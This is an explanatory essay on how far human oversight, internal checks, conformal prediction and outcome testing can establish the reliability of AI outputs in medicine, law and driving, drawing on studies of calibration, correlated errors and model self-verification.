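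For over a decade, courts have accepted software that sorts documents by relevance before a trial, because lawyers can measure its performance on a labelled sample. Williams explains that this worked because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. None of these conditions holds for a drafted argument, but they all hold for some uses of generative AI, such as extracting the termination date from each of 5,000 leases. Courts could ask for measured error rates for those uses now.

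### Green on oversight that legitimises flawed tools

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule an algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Nearly all were based on the assumption that people could supervise algorithms effectively. Green concluded that this assumption was mostly wrong, citing experiments in which people supervised algorithms poorly.

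In his view, such policies can do harm as well as failing to help. They create a false sense of security, which lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. An official can answer complaints about an inaccurate risk score by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. The policies also move blame from the agency and the vendor to the person overseeing the tool. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

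Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Defenders of oversight can point out that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A patient or defendant may want their side heard by a person with the authority to change the outcome. People also know things that never reached the system, as when a doctor overrides a recommendation because the patient mentions an allergy missing from the record. EU lawmakers did not rely on oversight alone. Article 14 aims particularly at risks that remain after a maker has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data and accuracy.

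These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't answer Green's objection when a rule requires less evidence because a person is involved. The FDA's fourth criterion works this way, and so would a risk rating that drops whenever a clinician reviews the output. In those cases, whoever benefits from the lower requirement should have to show that the reviewer catches errors. A hospital could test this without much difficulty by inserting known wrong outputs among the real ones, with a safeguard to stop them reaching patients, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Utah could do the same with the prescriptions in its physicians' weekly sample.

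## What checks and tests can establish in principle

A hospital can measure its reviewers' false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs they pass as correct, by planting known errors among real outputs and counting how many get through. Software can also do the checking. A confidence threshold, a second model, or a language model rereading its own draft can each sort outputs into those to act on and those to hold back.

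### How a check changes the error rate

Suppose a program reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 50 wrong. A check passes 95% of the correct readings. The hospital acts on whatever passes and sends the rest to a radiologist. How much safer this makes patients depends on how many wrong readings also pass.

| | Check passes 70% of wrong readings | Check passes 20% of wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted, of 950 | 903 | 903 |
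| Wrong readings accepted, of 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Error rate among accepted readings | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Readings sent to the radiologist | 62 | 87 |

In general, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and the check passes a share *t* of right outputs and *f* of wrong ones, the error rate among accepted outputs is *ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)*t*). The check multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by *f*/*t*. In the example, the weaker check cuts those odds by about a quarter and the stronger one by about four-fifths. A check that passes right and wrong outputs equally often does not change the odds, however many outputs it rejects.

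The error rate before the check matters too. If the program moves to a hospital where it gets 200 readings in 1,000 wrong, the stronger check leaves an error rate of 5%, even though it still catches four errors in five.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off*, summarise a check's benefit in a figure they call verifier gain:

gain = precision among accepted answers − the solver's accuracy

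The solver is the model that produces the answers, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. In the X-ray example, the gain is 1.3 percentage points for the weaker check and 3.9 for the stronger. Lu and colleagues designed the measure for systems that keep generating answers until the verifier accepts one. It gives the improvement that such a system approaches as the number of allowed attempts increases without limit. When rejected cases go to a radiologist instead, the gain applies only to the accepted cases.

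The accuracy of the check itself is a poor substitute for this figure, because a vendor could truthfully advertise a useless check as more accurate than a useful one. A check that passes everything judges 95% of these readings correctly, because 95% of them are right, but its gain is zero. The stronger check judges only 94% correctly, since it holds back 47 good readings, but it removes most of the errors.

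Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models and found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers. Checkers accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when their own answers were more similar to the solver's.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers each fail on 1% of cases. If they fail independently, both fail on the same case once in 10,000. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with correlation *ρ*:

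joint failure = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both error rates at 1% and a correlation of 0.3, both checkers fail on 0.0001 + 0.00297 of cases, or about 31 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. The second checker therefore misses about 31% of the first one's errors instead of 1%. If the two failed on exactly the same cases, the figure would be 100 in 10,000, and the second checker would catch none of the first one's errors.

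Correlation between checkers multiplies their joint failures most when each checker is rarely wrong. Two checkers that are each wrong a quarter of the time would both fail on 6% of cases if their errors were independent, and on only twice as many, 12%, if the correlation were 0.3. This helps to explain a result from Gorbett and colleagues, who took readings of truth and falsehood from the internal activity of 15 language models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the readings were taken another way. These models made many errors, so their accuracy mattered at least as much as their independence. In a system that must fail in fewer than one in a million cases, correlation would account for nearly all of the joint failures.

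Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a component called a voter compares the results. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The reliability calculations for these systems assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

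In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for software to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

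Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the million cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The causes were ordinary human errors. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in other programs. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and separate teams made mistakes in the same parts.

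Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they concluded that such systems may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that the technique fails. Its supporters still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The reliability of such systems has become a live question again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program.

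Language models also share mistakes when they vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli used the average correlation between their errors to calculate the number of effective votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and by this formula any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

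Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions, which have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

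### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

One family of internal checks comes with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range or a list of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The commonest version of the method works like this:

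1. Train a model on some of the patients whose results are known.
2. Run it on other patients with known results, say 99 of them, and record how far off each prediction was.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. Suppose it is 6 mmHg.
4. Give each new patient the model's prediction plus or minus 6. If the model predicts a drop of 12, the range is 6 to 18.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the error on that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the range contains the true result. This holds even for a bad model, because its larger errors produce wider ranges. For diagnoses, the method gives a list of candidate answers instead of a range, and a longer list indicates more doubt.

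The guarantee depends on labelled cases, meaning cases whose right answer someone has established. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that if there are too few, the method returns every possible answer. For a 95% guarantee, this happens with fewer than 19 cases. Even above the minimum, a small set can produce lists that contain the right answer less often than intended. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a model that classifies tissue images, using a fresh set of ten images each time and aiming for lists that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The average met the target, but 19% of the calibrations gave lists that contained it less than 85% of the time. With 200 images per set, such shortfalls disappeared. A hospital calibrates once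 or rarely, so its results depend on the particular set it draws.

The labelled cases must also resemble the cases in use. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee fails if the images change, or even if some diseases just become more common. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of COVID-19 data, the answer sets contained the correct answer about as often as intended during validation, but between 12% and 100% of the time on later data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) moved five kidney-disease models from patients in India to patients in Boston, and coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25% against a target of 90%. This was a deliberately harsh test on only 97 patients, with seven of the 24 inputs missing and filled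 in from the Indian data. It shows that the guarantee can fail badly, but gives little evidence of how often it would in practice.

Even when the cases do match, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Barber and colleagues point out that a 95% method could be wrong for every patient under 25 if it made up for this among older patients. It would meet its target exactly if one patient in twenty were under 25 and everyone else's range were right. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that the standard method reached its overall target but fell short for several clinically important groups.

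A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but no method can give one without assumptions about how outcomes vary between patients, unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. When measurements are as detailed as a patient's record, the data contain nobody exactly like the new patient, so they can't rule out that this patient differs sharply from the nearest matches. Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee of 95% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. The crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% overall, which makes the ranges very wide, and they proved that no method can do substantially better. Guarantees for groups chosen in advance, such as age bands, are achievable, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a range of options between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds for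 each individual.

The error rate can be higher than the method's overall rate for anyone who acts only when the list contains a single diagnosis. Suppose the method's lists include the true diagnosis for 95 of 100 patients. Fifty of the 100 receive a list of every possible diagnosis, and the other 50 receive a single diagnosis. The full lists can't miss the true diagnosis, so all five misses fall among the 50 patients with a single diagnosis, and the error rate there is 10%.

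### How much testing against outcomes can show

The most obvious limit on testing a system against known outcomes is the number of cases. If a system has a failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 3% limit for the first 100 patients in Utah's prescribing pilot.

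Only cases in which a failure could occur count as trials for that failure. A screening program, for example, can miss a cancer only in someone who has cancer. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a hospital needs to test it on about 300 people with cancer and find no misses. If five in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, the hospital would have to screen about 60,000 people and then wait to learn which of them had it.

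Fatal crashes are so rare that driverless cars would have to travel very far to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

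That calculation assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to show that cars with a fatality rate 20% below human drivers' rate were better, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
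| Miles to show a rate 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. The conclusion is strongest for deaths. Commercial fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, and their driving records show that comparing injuries and crashes is now practical. But if a company changes the software partway through, some of its miles come from a different system. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes, and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

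Software that controls aircraft has to meet even stricter targets for failure rates. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argues that no feasible amount of statistical testing can show that software meets them. It also argues that engineers can't get around this by combining two moderately reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates, because the multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently, and experiments can't confirm independence at such low failure rates either.

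### The argument that internal checks cannot replace outcomes

Since outside testing is slow and expensive, a company might prefer to rely on a good internal check. The argument against doing so has three steps:

1. A check is worth what its false acceptance rate in use makes it worth.
2. Nobody can read that rate off the system's own outputs.
3. Someone therefore has to measure it against known outcomes, on cases like those in use.

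If this is right, an internal check can't replace external validation, because external validation has to establish the value of the check.

The residual-error arithmetic supports the claim about what a check is worth, although the result also depends on how often the system is wrong and how many correct outputs the check passes. A user can see how many outputs the check rejects, but can't tell from that count alone whether a stricter check is catching more errors or holding back more correct outputs. The X-ray check, for example, rejected 62 readings in its weak form and 87 in its strong form.

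The claim about the system's own outputs needs more defence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) provide in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They considered a tester who knows everything about the old cases, and everything about the new cases except the right answers. They proved that this tester can work out a model's accuracy on the new cases only with assumptions strong enough to determine how the right answers relate to the inputs in those cases.

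In an invented example, a simple program diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. Last year it was wrong about 100 patients in 1,000. This winter, shadows have become much more common. One explanation is an outbreak, in which more people have pneumonia but it produces shadows as often as before. Another is that the hospital has started taking older patients, who have more shadows of every kind, and half of all shadows are still pneumonia.

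| Per 1,000 patients | Last year | This winter: outbreak | This winter: older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a shadow | 180 | 340 | 340 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 300 | 178 |
| False alarms | 90 | 70 | 170 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| All errors | 100 | 100 | 178 |

The program receives the same X-rays and gives the same diagnoses under both explanations, and any confidence score computed from the X-ray would also be the same. Yet the error rate is 10% under one explanation and almost 18% under the other. To find out which rate is correct, the hospital has to establish the true diagnosis for some of this winter's patients.

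Measuring a false acceptance rate takes many cases, because only the wrong outputs count towards it. Suppose a hospital establishes the truth for 1,000 X-rays and finds 50 wrong readings, ten of which the check passed. Its best estimate of the rate is 20%, but a rate from about 10% to 30% would fit the result reasonably well. The error rate among accepted readings could then be from 0.5% to 1.6%. These ranges are wide, but the result does rule out a false acceptance rate of 70%.

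An unmeasured check may well be removing most of the errors, but the hospital has no grounds for relying on it.

### Checks that consult an outside source

Some checks don't depend on the system's assessment of its own output. A program can look up every citation in a legal database, and a proof checker can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the last. The argument is too sweeping for checks like these. If the database is complete, an invented case won't be in it, so we can know that the lookup will catch invented cases without following thousands of filings through the courts. Some problems are also much easier to check than to solve. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

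The lookup shows only whether a case exists, but a client needs the whole argument to be sound. Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 passages, of which 50 are wrong: 20 cite invented cases and 30 misdescribe real ones. The lookup catches all 20 invented cases but accepts all 30 misdescriptions. Its false acceptance rate for bad passages is 60%, and 3.1% of the passages it accepts are wrong. If 45 of the 50 errors were invented cases, only 0.5% of the accepted passages would be wrong. Someone has to read a given tool's passages to find out what mix of errors it makes.

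Formal proofs have a similar limit. An engineer might prove that a car's braking rule always leaves a safe gap, given the correct distance to the car ahead. If a sensor measures that distance wrongly, the car may still crash even though the proof is valid. An outside source can therefore replace outcome data for the errors it can directly confirm or rule out, and is often the better choice for them. Finding out how many errors remain still requires measurement.

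### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Researchers have also found ways to estimate accuracy on new cases from models' outputs, without knowing the correct answers for those cases. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the change in how often pairs of models agree, from old cases to new ones, to predict the change in accuracy. Garg and colleagues also proposed a method, despite their impossibility proof. The tester finds the confidence level below which the share of outputs on old cases equals the known error rate. The share of new outputs below that level is then the estimated error rate on new cases. In their experiments, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

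These results are a real challenge because they suggest that the worst cases in the proof may be uncommon. A hospital might reasonably assume that this winter's shift is of a kind the method handles, but it would have difficulty knowing when that assumption was wrong. According to *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), such estimates are good on average over many shifts, but nothing indicates whether a particular estimate is good, and they are least reliable when the shift is large. The paper offers a bound that almost always holds, but this bound also depends on an assumption about the new data.

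Shared mistakes are the hardest to detect by comparing answers. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed testing safety software by running two versions on large numbers of cases and treating agreement as proof of correctness, to avoid working out the right answers. Knight and Leveson's result showed that this was flawed because separately written versions can fail on the same cases. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) tries to estimate how much error AI judges share with the reference answers used to assess them. The estimate requires the shared error to come from a single common cause, and every real panel of judges tested failed a preliminary check of this statistical model.

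Some errors can be proved from models' outputs alone. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if the person checking doesn't know which claim is true. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this check cannot distinguish them from two models that are right. When Gorbett and colleagues compared models' written answers, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. Models trained to be consistent would contradict themselves less often, so this method would expose fewer of their errors.

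Outputs can therefore reveal something about a check's failures, because they can show a minimum error rate. A person deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know the maximum, and establishing that without correct answers requires an assumption about the new cases. Falling agreement is a good reason to stop and investigate, but steady agreement is a much weaker reason to continue.

### Old tests and the case at hand

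An external test measures how a system, perhaps an earlier version of it, performed on past cases. It can't establish whether the system has read a new X-ray correctly, whereas a confidence score at least applies to that X-ray. A defender of internal checks could add that software changes so quickly that every external study is out of date by the time it is published.

These objections are mostly correct, but they also apply to internal checks. A confidence score of 94% is useful to a doctor only if the model's scores are well calibrated for patients like this one. Someone must have checked that calibration against outcomes, and the result can go out of date like any other test result. A new scanner that makes the program less accurate may also make its confidence scores less reliable. The impossibility of a conformal guarantee for each patient also supports this point, because a claim about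 an individual case depends on evidence from other cases or on assumptions.

Internal checks have an advantage over any past study because they run while the system is in use. A monitor can detect that a camera has gone dark, or that an image looks nothing like the ones used in training, and hand over to a person before anyone is hurt. If a hospital knows from its own patients that a check catches four errors in five, it can send the readings the check flags to a radiologist and save the radiologist's time on the rest.

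A hospital or a robotaxi company can also shorten the gap between test and use by determining the actual outcomes for a small random sample of current cases, and repeating this after each update. The sample should include outputs that the check passed, since false acceptances occur only among those. Until enough outcomes are known for a new version, the old figures for both the system and its check may no longer hold, and a high confidence score from the new version doesn't justify relaxing supervision.

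## How well AI models judge their own answers

A language model can check its own work in several ways, from stating a confidence score to declining to answer. Researchers have tested most of these checks on questions with known answers, which lets them measure how many wrong answers each check lets through. The results vary a great deal with the model, the task and the kind of check.

### Stated confidence

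The simplest check is to ask the model how sure it is. A developer can also read a probability directly from the model, because a language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking from the likely ones.

*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested two models on 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-6 Sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, stated a probability for each option. Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, returns only a probability for each option on a list, with no text. TypeSafe trained it so that these probabilities would match how often it is right.

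| | GPT-6 Sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 82.7% | 74.8% |
| Average confidence in the chosen answer | 97.3% | 81.1% |
| Answers given with at least 90% confidence | 93.2% | 52.9% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85.9% | 93.4% |
| Errors made with at least 90% confidence | 180 of 237 | 48 of 346 |

A doctor who accepted every answer from GPT-6 Sol would be wrong 17% of the time. If the doctor accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence, the error rate would still be 14%.

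GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores were better for ranking its answers than for estimating how likely each one was to be right. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident, about 94% were right, as good as Jev's result for its own most confident half. A doctor could use the scores to pick out the more reliable answers, but would need a set of questions with known answers to choose the cutoff.

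The accuracy of high-confidence answers also depends on the task. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases from medical journals, answers that Jev gave with at least 90% confidence were right 75.9% of the time, compared with 93.4% on the exam questions. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at that confidence level was higher on the diagnostic cases, at 91.1%, than on the exam questions, at 85.9%. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each model only once and call their findings preliminary, but Jev's drop in accuracy is too large to be explained by chance.

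Developers can often correct poor calibration with a simple adjustment. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found both strongly overconfident on medical exam questions. Adjusting a single parameter to spread the probabilities more evenly over the answer options removed most of the calibration error. But sending the least confident answers to a person helped substantially only with the more accurate model. A model that is right on 80% of questions would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 80% confidence, but those scores would not help a doctor decide which answers to check.

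Better models do not reliably give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester, so overconfidence is not inevitable. The record is worse for medical images. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews earlier studies that consistently found models overconfident when answering questions about such images, and more so when the images differed from those in training.

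### Agreement across repeated answers

Because a model picks its words partly at random, asking the same question several times can produce different answers. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a score called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. A program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely they are spread. In its simplest form, where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the score is:

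semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. If a model asked ten times which antibiotic to use names the same drug every time, the score is 0. Two drugs named five times each give 0.69, and ten different drugs give 2.30. A high score suggests that the model is making its answer up. The method improves on comparing wording because it counts "take it twice a day" and "one dose every 12 hours" as agreement, but it can only catch errors that vary between attempts.

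*Humanity's First Exam*, a recent Google benchmark (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), provides data on how often errors vary. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times without using tools. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to give four correct answers in a row on all four variants, 16 in total.

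GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were random, it would have been right on all 16 tries for about 70% of questions. It actually scored 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. The published figures imply that when one of its answers was wrong, three further tries were also all wrong more than 90% of the time. For the other four leading models, this happened roughly two-thirds of the time. Repeated wrong answers may differ from each other, so comparing them might still reveal some errors. Even so, a user would have learned little from asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question four times.

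Asking a different model would not always have helped either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while rarely failing the other three. People and models also found different things hard. Human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. They did best on images in an earlier, larger set of questions, whereas misread images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common mistakes were in judging position or direction and in counting objects, skills that radiologists depend on.

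The models usually gave no warning when their answers were wrong. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 7% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. Nobody labelled the correct answers in the same way, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether or not they are right.

### A second look by the same model

People often find it easier to check an answer than to produce one, and many AI products rely on the same being true of models. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* using questions about medical images, such as which side of the body shows an abnormality. Their framework, VeriMap, covered six open-weight models, five datasets and seven types of task. Each model answered a question, and was then given the image, the question and its answer in a new conversation and asked to judge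 whether the answer was correct.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected right ones. Medicine seems to be an especially bad case, because five of the models had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on samples of everyday images.

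Jin and colleagues then tested whether the models were lenient towards all wrong answers or only their own. Every model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the study found that all six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepted 60% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepted 78% of its own, and an odds ratio of 8.53 would mean it accepted 93%.

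In tests by Jin and colleagues, a model checking its own wrong answers was solving the same visual problem again and making the same mistake. The influence of seeing its earlier answer does not fully explain this. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem afresh, the new answer matched the old mistake, or was compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. Inattention to the image is not a sufficient explanation either. When each image was replaced with a similar one from the same dataset, the model still accepted 66.4% of the answers it had wrongly accepted and 70.4% of those it had correctly accepted. Some verdicts therefore depended on the image, but that dependence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

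Accuracy falls when a system uses these verdicts to revise its answers. After five rounds of revision, between 66.9% and 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but had been approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first attempt to 38.6%.

These models were small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Leading commercial models are far larger and more accurate, and their false acceptance rates on such images could be much lower, so the 71% figure should not be applied to them. The mechanism may still carry over, because a larger model that misreads a scan will also have to read the same scan to check itself.

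### Tests that could prove the answer wrong

Jin and colleagues also tried to repair the problem, with a procedure they call MirageCheck. It replaces the general question "is this correct?" with a narrow test that the answer could fail. Suppose a model has said that a chest X-ray shows fluid on the left, and has approved its own answer:

1. In a new conversation, the model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. This time it says the fluid is on the right.
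2. It turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which lung base looks white.
3. In another new conversation, the model sees only the image and this question, and records what the image shows.
4. It compares the recorded observation with both answers, in random order. The first answer stays approved only if the observation supports it.

The second answer only helps define what the model should look for and does not count as a vote. When Jin and colleagues removed the step that creates the narrow question, false acceptances on a test subset rose from 53.0% to 72.4%.

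Across all models and datasets, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method tested. The paper also reports an improvement of 14.6 points, which does not match these averages. In the five-round loop, MirageCheck stopped accuracy from falling but did not raise it from 41.3%.

MirageCheck only partly fixes this problem. The averages imply that it also rejected about 38% of right answers, roughly twice as many as the plain second look. Based on the shares of wrong and right answers each method accepted, the plain second look lowers the odds that an accepted answer is wrong by less than a sixth, and MirageCheck lowers them by just over a third. With models that get only 41% of first answers right, nearly half of the answers MirageCheck approved would still be wrong. On the hardest dataset, which tests expert medical knowledge, it was barely better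 than chance.

### Checkers from another model family

A different model might catch errors that the first one misses. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from another model family and the smallest when models checked their own answers. They tested 37 models, with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, on questions from nine benchmarks. They compared different checkers using only the 21 models that, after initial training on text, were trained to follow instructions or to reason.

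Models that were more accurate at solving problems tended to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other model families. In two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, reasoning training made them better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but worse at checking their own.

Lu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, more favourable to these models, for why a separate second check adds little. Reasoning models already check their answers as they work, so a second pass finds fewer of the errors that are easy to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek-R1, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older model families. These counts support the explanation, but they don't show that the checks worked.

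The gains were also larger for puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions. Medicine and law involve both kinds of work. A second pass could plausibly catch a dose that does not match the patient's weight, or a filing deadline counted from the wrong date. It is much less suited to deciding whether a rash is eczema or whether a court's remark was part of its ruling.

### When self-correction helps

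Some evidence supports self-checking. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. The model answered each question, judged its answer, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second.

The model approved 68% of its wrong answers, close to the figure in VeriMap. It also approved 98% of its right answers, so it rarely raised a false alarm. In 1,000 answers with these rates, 755 would be right and 245 wrong. The model would flag about 78 of the wrong answers and only 15 of the right ones. Five in six flags would therefore be justified, and users should take them seriously. Approval should reassure users much less, because 18% of the 907 approved answers would still be wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers before the check.

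Flagging an error is also easier than fixing it. Gemma changed nearly all of the wrong answers it had flagged, but only about a third of the new answers were right. A lawyer who received only the revised answer would not know that the model had flagged its first answer and that the new one was probably wrong too. It would be safer to show the flag and let the lawyer look up the answer.

The loss of accuracy in VeriMap is compatible with the gain here because the conditions differed. Gemma started with three-quarters of its answers right, answered questions about facts it had often learned, and made one revision. The medical models started with fewer than half right, had to reread an image they had already misread, and made five revisions.

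Training can make checking part of how a model answers, and longer reasoning gives the model more room to check. In Humanity's First Exam, switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistent accuracy, the share of question groups with 16 correct answers in a row, from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from non-vision questions. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. This fits the difference Lu and colleagues found between types of task.

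Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that reasoning did not reduce GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence on the medical exam questions. It raised accuracy by 2 points, but average confidence rose by about as much. Training aimed directly at confidence works better. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) trained a small open-weight model to copy Jev's probabilities on legal questions, without giving it any correct answers, and it became well calibrated on that test. A law firm could run such a model on its own computers, though the model would also copy Jev's errors.

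### Checks against retrieved documents

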